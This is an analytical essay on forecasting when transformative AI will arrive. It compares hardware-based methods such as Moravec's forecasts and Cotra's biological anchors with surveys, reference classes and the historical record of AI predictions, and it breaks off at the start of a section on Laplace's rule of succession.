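# Forecasting transformative AI without relying on hardware trends

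## What is being forecast, and why would anyone leave hardware out?

Forecasting transformative AI means estimating when artificial intelligence will change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, or how likely such a change is by a given year. Governments, AI developers and funders of safety research want these estimates to judge how long they have to prepare. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) states that there is no established method for making such judgments well, and that the people who know most about AI are not experts in forecasting.

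Many of the best-known forecasts of transformative AI start from hardware, particularly compute, the amount of computation used to train or run AI systems. Others start from the time researchers have already spent trying to build transformative AI, the record of earlier technologies, economic history, arguments about how AI research works, trends in what AI systems can do, or the pooled judgment of many people.

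### The targets

Forecasters disagree partly because they are predicting the dates of different events. Transformative AI is defined by its effects. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review of the field, trace the term to Holden Karnofsky, who in 2016 described AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. (Language models wrote most of the RAND text and the human authors checked it, so it is more useful as a guide to other people's work than as evidence.) Later forecasters often replaced this with something measurable, such as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. It is hard to judge whether either version has been met. The world economy grew far more between 1940 and 2020 than in the eight decades that historians usually give to the industrial revolution,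 so one could argue that ordinary software has already met Karnofsky's looser wording. The growth version is too narrow, because AI could upend who holds power or who has work without accelerating growth anything like tenfold.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is defined by ability, as AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human. Organisations set the threshold differently. OpenAI's charter refers to "most economically valuable work", without specifying which work counts or how much of it is "most". In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind plan for a system that matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. That standard is far higher than an average worker's, but a system could meet it without being able to do physical work such as fitting a boiler.

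Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers about "high-level machine intelligence". In the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues told respondents that it exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents had to ignore tasks for which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider feasibility, not adoption. This definition is stricter than most definitions of AGI because it includes physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than human workers. AI Impacts also asks a smaller group about full automation of labour, which arrives when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers.

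AI Impacts fielded its latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on the results, the researchers surveyed gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by 2042 and of machines able to do all occupations by 2098. One would expect the two dates to be close, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, and the survey team does not know why they are 56 years apart. Grace and colleagues, who found the same puzzle in earlier rounds, list some possible reasons. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. The question about occupations came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and after a request to name a job likely to be among the last to be automated. Thinking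 about specific jobs may have made people more cautious. Some respondents may also have pictured adoption despite being told not to.

A harder target can also move the date simply because it takes longer to reach. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 when machines would be able to do given shares of paid human work. The median answers put even odds on 90 percent in 25 years and on 99 percent in 50. Going from 90 to 99 percent would therefore take as long as getting from the 2018 level to 90 percent.

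Definitions are also sometimes misreported. Sarma and colleagues at one point attach to the AI Impacts survey a definition from an older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, in which machines need only carry out "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They also describe full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment, which respondents were actually told to ignore. Their distinction between stages is still useful. A capability may exist inside one company before it spreads into products, and only later affect productivity, labour markets or national security. AGI, high-level machine intelligence and full automation of labour all concern what machines could do, while transformative AI concerns the effects of those capabilities, so a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be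 right.

### Inside and outside views

Two forecasters with the same target may look for evidence in quite different places. The standard illustration comes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who used it with Dan Lovallo in a 1993 article on risk taking. A team designing an academic curriculum wants to know how long the job will take. The members can take the inside view and study the job itself, including what the curriculum has to contain, how able they are, and how much they have finished. Or they can take the outside view and start from how long earlier teams took to design similar curricula. Forecasters also call the outside view reference class forecasting, where the reference class is the set of past cases they compare with the present one. Kahneman had belonged to such a team. Its members took the inside view and expected to finish years earlier than they did, although one of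 them knew how other teams had fared.

The two terms have since taken on more meanings. *Inside vs. outside view*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, notes that people also use "inside view" to mean what a person concludes alone, before allowing for others' disagreement, or a first-person rather than a third-person perspective. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later published AI forecasts, argued in 2021 for replacing the terms with more precise ones.

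The original sense is the useful one for AI timing. A forecaster taking an outside view might ask how long comparable research projects took, or how often a new technology has transformed the economy. One taking an inside view might examine what present systems lack and how fast researchers are supplying it. Neither view has to involve hardware. A forecast based on chips is mostly an inside view because it models how this particular technology comes about, but a researcher can also take an inside view by reasoning from the weaknesses of current training methods, without considering chips at all. Leaving hardware out therefore does not by itself give a forecaster the protection that the curriculum team lacked.

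### What a hardware-based forecast does

A forecaster using hardware trends first projects how much compute AI developers will have each year, based on chip prices, chip performance and spending on chips. The forecaster then estimates how much compute transformative AI would require. Nobody has built such a system, so this estimate has to be based on something else. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report, the best-known example, used brains and evolution. The forecast date is the year when available compute exceeds required compute. If today's largest training run uses an amount C, that amount grows by a factor g each year, and transformative AI requires R, then the wait in years is log(R/C) divided by log(g). For example, if the requirement were 1,000 times today's largest run, the wait would be about five years if compute grew fourfold a year and about ten if it doubled. In practice,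 forecasters use a range of values for each number, which gives them a probability for every year. They also tend to count better algorithms as extra hardware and call the combined quantity effective compute.

### Reasons to set hardware aside

The formula's weakness is that analysts can measure C and g, at least roughly, but not the requirement, R. Suppose that reasonable estimates of R span a factor of ten billion. The forecast dates at the two ends of that range would be almost 17 years apart if growth is fourfold a year, and 33 years apart if it is twofold. Better data on chips would not narrow this gap.

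Sarma and colleagues also point out that a given amount of compute does not determine a level of ability. Shah and colleagues assume as background that general capabilities will not make large discontinuous jumps while inputs such as compute and research effort increase gradually. Even if they are right, ability could climb steadily with compute for years without anyone knowing how much more compute AGI would require. They say they do not rely on any limit to the rate of progress in calendar time, but anyone forecasting dates has to estimate that rate. Developers are also changing how they use their compute. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding, meaning running finished models to write software, had grown a hundredfold in six months. A forecaster who counted only chips,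 or only the largest training run, would miss such a shift.

Another reason to leave hardware out is that forecasts built on the same hardware projection share its error. If five groups build different models but all use the same projection of chip supply, averaging their dates tends to cancel the groups' separate mistakes but does not reduce the error in the projection. The variance of the average is s² + e²/n, where s² is the variance of the shared error, e² that of each group's own independent error, and n the number of groups; adding groups shrinks only the second term. Sarma and colleagues observe that surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models have all moved towards earlier dates, and they treat the agreement as a stronger signal because the methods are independent. That independence is doubtful, because survey respondents and market traders can read the compute-based forecasts,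 and some surely do. A method that never used hardware projections would not share their error, so it would be worth having even if it were somewhat less accurate on its own.

The hardware trend may also break. Sarma and colleagues name a technical plateau, compute bottlenecks, tighter credit, public backlash and regulation as possible causes of another "AI winter", a long slump like those the field has been through before. The trend could also speed up. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that in August 2025, experts and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments) gave an 8 to 20 percent chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. By the formula above, a tripling would cut the wait remaining at that point to a third. But part of such a jump would come from better algorithms, so the estimate is more about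 the combined trend of hardware and algorithms than about chips. If hardware has been driving other trends in AI, a break in either direction would probably change those too, so forecasters cannot avoid this risk just by extrapolating a different trend.

### The case for keeping it

Compute is among the best-measured inputs to AI progress. Chips have prices and published specifications, and analysts can measure a training run in operations, but they have no such unit for research talent or good ideas. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis in which Jaime Sevilla and Edu Roldán of Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated that the training compute of leading models grows by a factor of four to five each year. They also point to scaling laws, the finding that a language model's errors in predicting text fall in a regular way as developers add compute and data. However, fewer errors in predicting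 text do not translate directly into an ability to do a job, and companies keep many of the relevant figures secret.

Researchers' opinions also provide decent evidence for including compute in a forecast, but poor evidence for relying on it alone. Grace and colleagues asked researchers to imagine that the past decade had seen only half as much of each of five inputs: researcher effort, the fall in the cost of computing, work on training datasets, funding, and progress in algorithms. Respondents thought that halving the fall in computing costs would have slowed AI the most, and that halving researcher effort or algorithmic progress would have slowed it the least. The answers were fairly even across the five, though, which Grace and colleagues take as evidence against the common view that cheap computing is the dominant driver of AI progress. They also found suspiciously many answers of exactly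 0 or 100 percent and think that some people may have misunderstood the question.

Hardware is also difficult to leave out because the trend in almost any measure of AI ability partly reflects how fast developers were adding chips. Extending that trend means assuming that they will keep adding them at a similar pace. Critics can dispute this assumption when a forecaster states a growth rate for compute, but it can go unnoticed when it is built into another trend.

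### Three degrees of leaving it out

The strictest version leaves compute out of the calculation entirely. For example, a forecaster can estimate the chance of success next year from the number of years researchers have already tried and failed. But if the forecaster measures past effort in computation instead of years, the forecast depends on hardware again.

A looser version keeps compute as one input among several. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, takes this approach in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), which forecasts when an Automated Coder will arrive. An Automated Coder is AI so useful that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than give up using AI for coding. The group's model is based on effective compute, but they use what AI systems do to estimate how much of it an Automated Coder requires. At first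 they used the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a system completes at a stated success rate. They came to see large weaknesses in this measure, because it is unclear which horizon would be enough, or whether any finite one would, and because people disagree strongly about the shape of the trend. They now have two alternatives, the revenue of AI companies and coding uplift, which is how much AI speeds up software engineers at those companies. For uplift, which they prefer, they estimate how long (uplift − 1) takes to double and extend that trend to the level of an Automated Coder. The compute requirement, which is the hardest number to estimate in a hardware-based forecast, therefore comes from evidence other than hardware, though a wrong projection of compute could still shift the date.

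Forecasters can also use compute only as a check. If extending a trend in AI ability gives a date of 2032, a forecaster can ask whether developers could keep adding compute until then as fast as they did while the trend was forming. If that would take more chips, electricity or money than anyone could supply, either the date is too early or something other than hardware must sustain the trend. This check doesn't require an estimate of how much compute the target needs, which is the weakest number in hardware-based forecasting. But it can only give a reason to move a date later, so a forecast of 2080 would pass easily even if it were too cautious.

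## How have long-range forecasts of AI fared, with and without hardware?

### The founders' forecasts

Most early researchers who predicted when human-level AI would arrive did not project hardware trends. They reasoned from how quickly the first programs had learned to prove theorems and play board games, and they were far too optimistic. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had written some of those programs, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, 29 years after their deadline. In 1965 Simon wrote that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years, which is close to what AI Impacts now calls high-level machine intelligence. AI pioneer Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation.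 In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human in three to eight years, although he disputed the quotation.

Later writers have sometimes made the founders of AI sound more reckless than they were. In their proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where the field got its name, the organisers hoped that a selected group could make a significant advance on one or more problems, such as language and abstraction, by working on them for a summer. That was too optimistic, but it was not a forecast of AGI. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who studies AI predictions, said in a talk that the organisers were basically predicting AGI or something near it from a few months of work. Sceptics made mistakes as well. By Armstrong's account, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus claimed nine years after Dartmouth that AI had nearly reached its limit.

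The famous optimists may not have been typical of their colleagues, whose forecasts are mostly forgotten. In the early 1970s Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, surveyed computer scientists about when machines would reach human level. He had about ten times as many respondents as there are known public predictions from before 1980, and most of them seem to have expected, correctly, that human-level AI would not arrive by 2014.

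### Ninety-five predictions

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed 95 predictions of when AI would arrive, taken from a database assembled by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The most common prediction was 15 to 25 years from the time of writing. Experts' predictions contradicted each other considerably, and Armstrong and Sotala could not tell them apart from non-experts' predictions or from past predictions that had already failed.

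Because these forecasts cluster around 20 years whether the state of research is good or bad, a single one is weak evidence of when AI will arrive. If everyone in every decade predicted AI in 20 years, the only people to get within five years of the right date would be those who happened to write 15 to 25 years before AI arrived, and they would have known nothing the others didn't. Today's 20-year forecasts could still be right.

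Armstrong used some judgment to turn written predictions into dates. In *AI timeline prediction data*, he explains that he read extracts from the original papers to interpret phrases such as "within thirty years" and "during this century", which might mean a range or an end-date. He used only dates that the forecaster had given or the midpoint of a range, so "during this century" in a prediction made in 2000 could become 2050 or 2100. He also included his own 2007 prediction of AI in 2207, which he classified as non-expert and no longer stands by.

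In 2016 Katja Grace explained in AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* that the comparison of experts with non-experts rested on an error in constructing and interpreting a spreadsheet. The error came to light because the public dataset did not divide people into experts and non-experts. Sotala (2016) agreed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, explaining that a misunderstanding about what his codes for the data meant had led to a false conclusion in the paper. He added that Grace could find the mistake only because he and Armstrong had published their data.

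People still cite the original finding, but the correction undermines part of it. The overall cluster at 15 to 25 years still holds because it does not depend on who counts as an expert. The correction does remove the support for the claims that experts and non-experts cluster alike and that their predictions are indistinguishable. It does not show that the two groups differ, and it alone gives no reason to think that experts did better.

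According to its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, AI Impacts also cleaned the underlying data by removing duplicates, second predictions made by the same person within ten years, and summary results of large surveys, which the original had listed as individual predictions. Michie's survey seems to have been one of these entries. The original list therefore gave a magazine quotation the same weight as a survey of dozens of computer scientists. The original list's headline results also pool predictions made by all methods, so they cannot show whether people who ignored hardware did worse than people who relied on it.

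### Computers the size of a brain

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made the best-known early forecast of AI based on hardware in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He estimated how much computing the retina does, because scientists understood its computations better than those of any other part of the nervous system, and scaled that up to about 10^13 (ten trillion) operations per second for the whole brain. Extending the trend in computing power, he concluded that supercomputers would reach this level by about 2010 and that human-level AI would arrive at the same time.

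Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, which retells this history as a largely invented dialogue, credits Moravec with predicting almost exactly when the hardware would arrive, and dates its actual arrival to 2008. By the usual measure of supercomputer speed, it arrived even earlier, since Japan's Earth Simulator was running at more than 30 trillion operations per second in 2002. Either way, the hardware existed by 2010 without the AI he had forecast. In the formula for hardware-based forecasts, Moravec's estimate of the supply of compute was about right, or a little low, but his estimate of the requirement was wrong. This is about as clear a test as the method has had. In 1999, eleven years after his first forecast, he postponed the date by thirty years, to 2040.

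Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, used similar reasoning around 2000 and arrived at the late 2020s. According to Yudkowsky, Kurzweil calculated in 2001 that matching a human brain takes 2 × 10^16 operations per second and that a $1,000 computer would deliver this in 2023. The fastest consumer graphics card of that year fell well short. It cost about $1,600 and performed around 10^14 operations per second at standard precision. Even in its fastest low-precision modes, it delivered roughly a tenth of the predicted operations per dollar. If Kurzweil's date for human-level AI proves right, it will be partly because companies bought far more expensive machines than he had in mind.

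The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) judges that this way of forecasting has a "surprisingly good track record", because the forecasts of Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg hold up well against what their contemporaries probably would have said. That judgment is generous, since Moravec's first date failed, his second is still 14 years away, and the dates that Kurzweil and Legg gave have not arrived. Their forecasts look good because many forecasters in the 2020s also expect AGI around 2030, but this compares old forecasts with new ones rather than with events. The comparison with their contemporaries is also uncertain, because nobody has compiled what a representative group of people in 2000 expected. Michie's respondents, a generation earlier, did not all expect AI in the following decade.

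### Biological anchors, step by step

By 2020 forecasters had data on how modern AI systems learn. Ajeya Cotra, then working for Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, used it to build a far more careful version of Moravec's argument. She cautioned that her *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) might contain errors and did not express the organisation's institutional view, but it became the standard reference. According to Epoch AI's 2022 guide to the report, *Grokking Bioanchors*, its central question is when an AI project could afford enough compute to train a "transformative model", meaning a single model that would amount to transformative AI if many copies of it were run.

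The first half of the calculation estimates how much compute, meaning the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP), such a training run would take with the algorithms of 2020. Moravec had asked how fast a brain runs, while Cotra asked how much compute it would take to produce one by training. Because that question can be understood in several ways, she used six comparisons, called the biological anchors.

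| Anchor | What it assumes training would require | Median compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computation a human brain performs from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback within about 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | A model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
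| Neural network, long horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | All the computation in nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10 percent covers the chance that every anchor is much too low.

For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that about 10^21 creatures were alive at any time and that the average one computed about as much as a nematode worm. She gave the lifetime anchor little weight because engineers usually build things that are less efficient than their natural counterparts, and because the anchor implied a substantial chance that systems built by 2020 would already have been transformative.

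The three neural network anchors together receive 65 percent of the weight. For each, Cotra estimated how much computing a brain-like model does per "subjective second", the time in which it takes in as much data as a person does in one second. For a language model, this is three or four words. She then multiplied that by the number of subjective seconds of data that training would need. The amount of data depends on how many parameters the model has (the adjustable values that training sets) and on its effective horizon length, which is roughly how much data it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback immediately. A model learning to run a company might get feedback only after months, so its training would require far more computing. According to Epoch AI, Cotra considered the horizon length the largest source of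 uncertainty in the report.

The second half of the calculation estimates when someone could pay for the training run. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed for a given result every two to three years, and that the price of compute would halve about every two and a half years until it had fallen a millionfold. She also assumed that spending on the largest run would rise quickly until 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1 percent of the GDP of the largest national economy, a ceiling she based on projects such as the Manhattan Project.

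Halving every two and a half years means that algorithms and prices each multiply effective compute by about 1.3 a year. Spending multiplies it by another 1.4, so effective compute grows about 2.5-fold a year. The largest training run in 2020, for OpenAI's GPT-3, took around 10^23 FLOP. At that growth rate, training runs would reach the medium-horizon anchor about 29 years later, in 2049. Cotra's full model used probability distributions and a faster start but gave nearly the same result, with about an 8 percent chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47 percent before 2050 and 78 percent before 2100. She rounded the median to 2050.

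### "The trick that never works"

Yudkowsky argued in 2021 that Cotra had repeated Moravec's mistake with better data. In his view, the date of AGI depends on how much hardware exists, how much people know about building minds, and how much hardware a given level of knowledge requires. Forecasters can graph the first but not the second, and they know almost nothing about the third. He thought they were concentrating on hardware because it is easier to measure, and that this would not tell them when AGI will arrive.

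He also denied that brains and evolution are useful guides to how much computation AGI requires. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because everyone knows that brains and chips use energy differently. They also use computation differently, and he thought people find the comparison of computation more persuasive only because they know less about it. The estimated requirement will tend to be too high, because knowledge accumulates and someone will probably find a method that needs less computation than whichever looks most efficient today.

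Yudkowsky's most specific argument tested the forecast's assumptions against past progress. If better algorithms only halve compute needs every two to three years, then 2017 methods should have been able to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, with about twice the compute. Methods from 2006 should have been able to play professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times the compute of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a leading professional in 2016. Yudkowsky found both implausible. He also noted that a 2020 report with a median forecast of 2050 fits an old joke, attributed to Charles Platt, that forecasters always put strong AI thirty years away.

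In 1999, aged 19, Yudkowsky called 2020 the most realistic estimate for when an AI would improve itself beyond human level, and he expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015. He counts the 2020 forecast among the failed attempts to predict AI's arrival from biology, and he reasonably asked readers not to hold it against the argument.

Holden Karnofsky, then co-CEO of Open Philanthropy, replied that Yudkowsky had misread the report. Cotra had asked when it would become affordable to reach transformative AI by scaling up the methods of 2020, an expensive route, without assuming that it would come that way. Karnofsky took her answer as a rough upper limit on the likely wait, so an argument that someone will find a cheaper route would only make that limit more likely to hold. He had also concluded from the report, with fewer assumptions, that models would probably reach a size comparable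 to the human brain within a decade or so, and that even some of the most extreme compute requirements would probably become affordable this century.

Treating the model's estimate as an upper bound is a good defence of the method but a weaker defence of how people used it. Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, recalls that the model's results, about 15 percent by 2036 and a median near 2050, were roughly her overall view at the time. Someone who treats an estimate as an upper bound should have an earlier median than the estimate gives. The bound also may not hold. Lin, in *Biological Anchors external review*, questions whether the architectures of 2022 would scale to AGI. She also points out that nobody knows how to specify a set of designs that a computer could search efficiently and that includes one capable of reaching AGI. Without such a set, having as much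 compute as evolution used does not guarantee that anyone could repeat what evolution did.

### Which inputs were wrong

The blogger Scott Alexander reviewed Cotra's report in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026). He concluded that she was right about most of the difficult things, especially that progress would come from scale and that forecasters could measure it in effective compute, but that her date was about twenty years too late. He mainly blames her assumption that algorithms would improve by 30 percent a year, when they had improved by about 200 percent. He considers her close on spending and the price of compute, but says she left out a smaller factor, that companies would run each training job for longer.

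Cotra had said that this was the input she had thought about least. Her main evidence came from Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown at OpenAI, who in 2020 retrained six image-recognition models published between 2012 and 2019 and measured how much compute each needed to match the 2012 one. The amount had fallen 44-fold, halving about every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower rate, a halving every two to three years, reasoning that researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for transforming the world. Alexander attributes the error to the choice of task. Later research found that the measured speed of algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between tasks. Matching a 2012 image classifier was an easy task on which researchers had already found most of the savings, while much more remained to be found at the frontier.

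The same arithmetic as before, run from 10^23 FLOP in 2020 to the medium-horizon anchor, gives a rough idea of how much each error mattered. The corrected inputs, which Alexander takes from Epoch AI's data, have compute growing 3.6-fold and algorithms improving threefold each year.

| Inputs | Yearly growth in effective compute | Year the anchor is reached |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025 | 2.5× | 2049 |
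| The same, but with algorithms halving compute needs every 16 months | 3.1× | 2043 |
| Only algorithmic progress corrected | 5.6× | 2035 |
| Only physical compute corrected | 4.8× | 2037 |
| Both corrected | 10.8× | 2031 |

On these numbers, the error in algorithmic progress was only slightly larger than the error in the growth of physical compute. The comparison is a little unfair to Cotra, who expected faster growth between 2020 and 2025 than afterwards. Alexander's retrospective also appears to contain a mistake. He writes that Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but elsewhere he gives that figure for physical compute alone, and growth that fast would have put her median near 2041. *Takeoff speeds update*, the recalculation he seems to rely on, gives 2.5-fold as the old assumption and about 12-fold as the measured rate.

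The recalculation also weakens the claim that one bad input explains everything. It starts from Tom Davidson's 2023 model, which extended Cotra's approach to include AI speeding up AI research and originally predicted full automation of the economy around 2040. According to *Takeoff speeds update*, the new growth rates alone move that date only to late 2034. To reach about 2030, the recalculation also assumes that the AI systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5 percent of AI research tasks. There is little hard evidence for this assumption, yet it accounts for about half of the shift. It does so by lowering the compute requirement, which nobody can measure, from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP.

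The main complaint in *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, is that estimating the requirement was the hard part and Cotra got it seriously wrong, so Yudkowsky's point about method stands. This may turn out to be right, but it is too early to tell. At the corrected growth rates, a 2027 training run would use about 10^30 FLOP in 2020 terms. If transformative AI comes that year, the medium-horizon anchor will have been too high by a factor of about 20,000. If it comes in 2031 or 2032, the anchor will have been about right and the error will have come entirely from the growth rates. If it comes in 2045, the anchor will have been too low, a possibility few of the report's critics in 2026 seem to be considering.

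Alexander thinks the choice of anchors mattered little, because the highest and lowest cancel out and the differences between them are small compared with the twelve orders of magnitude to be covered. That is hard to accept for the most heavily weighted anchors, because the short-horizon and long-horizon versions differ by a factor of 100,000, or about 13 years at the growth Cotra assumed. At the faster growth, the gap shrinks to about five years, so Alexander's point is stronger now than it was in 2020.

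David Schneider-Joseph, a commenter on the retrospective, found a different weakness, which Alexander (2026), in *Open Thread 422*, thought everyone might have missed. Cotra had estimated that the algorithms of 2020 were a few hundred times less efficient than the brain, based on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. These have almost nothing to do with the state of machine learning in 2020. Someone using them in 2000 would have reached much the same estimate, so the starting point of Cotra's forecast depended partly on when she wrote it. The forecaster in 2000 would then have credited twenty more years of algorithmic progress, a factor of more than three billion at threefold a year, and predicted an earlier date.

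Yudkowsky's test of the model against the past was a good one, because it pointed to the input that turned out to be most wrong, the rate of algorithmic progress. With algorithms improving threefold a year, the methods of 2006 would have needed about 60,000 times AlphaGo's compute to play Go at a professional level, which is much easier to believe than the earlier figure of 16 times. But this corrects the model without discarding it. His prediction that a new paradigm would make the calculation obsolete has not come true so far. Alexander counts only one relevant break in trend since 2020, the move around 2024 to let models compute for longer before answering, and he does not consider it large enough to qualify. He does credit Yudkowsky for expecting a date before 2050 on the grounds that either deep learning would succeed sooner or people would find something else.

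Other critics also questioned how Cotra's report handled algorithms. A blogger writing as Nostalgebraist complained that the whole report depended on hardware continuing to improve, and added in passing that its forecast for algorithms relied on one paper about image classifiers. Marius Hobbhahn, of the safety organisation Apollo Research, thought in 2022 that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed. He also thought the model was overconfident because it used fixed numbers, rather than ranges, for quantities such as the rate of algorithmic progress. Ranges might have shown how much the forecast depended on these quantities. With fixed numbers, the model gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as the median forecast of 2026.

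### What other technology forecasts suggest

Forecasts of technology in general provide a larger sample. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An Examination of Factors Affecting Accuracy in Technology Forecasts*, tested whether nine attributes of a forecast affect its accuracy. Only method and time horizon had a statistically significant effect, with quantitative methods more accurate than qualitative ones and short-range forecasts more accurate than long-range ones. The events that experts predicted were the most likely to happen eventually, but quantitative methods gave more accurate dates. Predicted dates were too late about as often as they were too early, so routinely adding years to technology forecasts would not have helped.

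Forecasts about computers also did better than most, though the reason was not clear from the data. Richard Albright had found a similar pattern in 2002, when he reviewed a hundred innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had listed in 1967 as very likely before the end of the century. Judges considered about 80 percent of the computing and communications forecasts correct, compared with fewer than half in every other field. Albright attributed the difference to steady long-run improvement in the underlying components, the kind of trend that hardware-based forecasts of AI extrapolate.

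This is moderate evidence for basing forecasts on numbers and against trusting anyone's intuition about a date. It is much weaker evidence for using hardware trends in particular, because trends in what AI systems can do are also quantitative. Hardware forecasts can also be accurate without showing when AI will arrive. Moravec predicted the speed of supercomputers 22 years ahead and would have scored well on that in reviews like these, but his graph did not show how fast a computer must be to become a mind.

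### What can be scored by late 2026

| Forecast | Claim | Uses hardware? | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1958 | Computer chess champion by 1968 | No | Wrong by 29 years |
| Simon, 1965 | Machines able to do any human work by 1985 | No | Wrong |
| Minsky, 1967 | AI substantially solved within a generation | No | Wrong on any ordinary reading |
| Moravec, 1988 | Brain-scale supercomputers by 2010 | Yes | Right, or slightly late |
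| Moravec, 1988 | Human-level AI by 2010 | Yes | Wrong |
| Moravec, 1999 | Human-level AI by 2040 | Yes | Open |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | Brain-scale computing for $1,000 in 2023 | Yes | Wrong by a factor of ten or more |
| Kurzweil and Legg, about 2000 | Human-level AI in the late 2020s | Yes | Open |
| Biological anchors, 2020 | Effective compute growing about 2.5-fold a year | Yes | Much too slow so far |
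| Biological anchors, 2020 | Even odds of transformative AI by about 2050 | Yes | Open |

The score given to the 1993 forecast by Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, can depend heavily on which sentence is used. In the abstract of his lecture for NASA, he predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, a deadline that passed in 2023. In the lecture itself, he said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. Yudkowsky considers the range the more serious forecast and suspects that the thirty years alluded to Platt's joke. If he is right, the forecast period has four years left.

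The open forecasts also differ in how much they will eventually reveal. A date can simply be wrong, but a probability needs a score. If transformative AI arrives before 2030, the 8 percent that biological anchors gave to that outcome earns a Brier score of 0.85, which is terrible. If it does not, the score is 0.006, which is excellent but which anyone who had said "not before 2030" would match or beat. One event cannot say much about a method either way. The intermediate claims about compute, prices and algorithms are more useful, because they come due every year. (Forecasters have made many more such claims since 2021, and those allow a much better test.)

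The forecasters in the table who ignored hardware wrote in the 1950s and 1960s and gave short deadlines, all of which have passed. Those who used hardware mostly wrote from 1988 onwards and gave longer deadlines, fewer of which have passed. Counting failures is therefore not enough to conclude that forecasts using hardware did better. The only dated forecast of human-level AI from hardware that has fallen due, Moravec's first, also failed.

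The forecasters in the table are also there because people remembered them. Simon and Minsky are remembered as examples of overconfidence, and Kurzweil and Legg get attention because their dates now look plausible. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, likewise chose their five case studies from predictions that were already famous. If fifty people in 2000 had picked years for human-level AI at random between 2010 and 2100, two or three of them would have landed between 2025 and 2029, and they would be getting attention in 2026 too. Testing whether Kurzweil and Legg had more than luck would require the other hardware-based forecasts from around 2000, including those that put AI in 2012 or 2070, and nobody seems to have collected them.

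## What do the decades of trying so far say about the odds?

Researchers have been trying to build AGI since the Dartmouth conference of 1956, so far without success. A forecaster can turn that fact into a probability without knowing anything about chips or what present systems can do. The simplest way is to treat each year as an attempt and ask how likely the next one is to succeed, given that all the earlier ones failed.

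### Counting the years

Dividing past successes by past attempts gives a probability of zero for AGI, as it would for anything that has not happened yet. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a better method while considering the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. His rule of succession assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, p, and that before the first attempt all values of p between 0 and 1 are equally likely.

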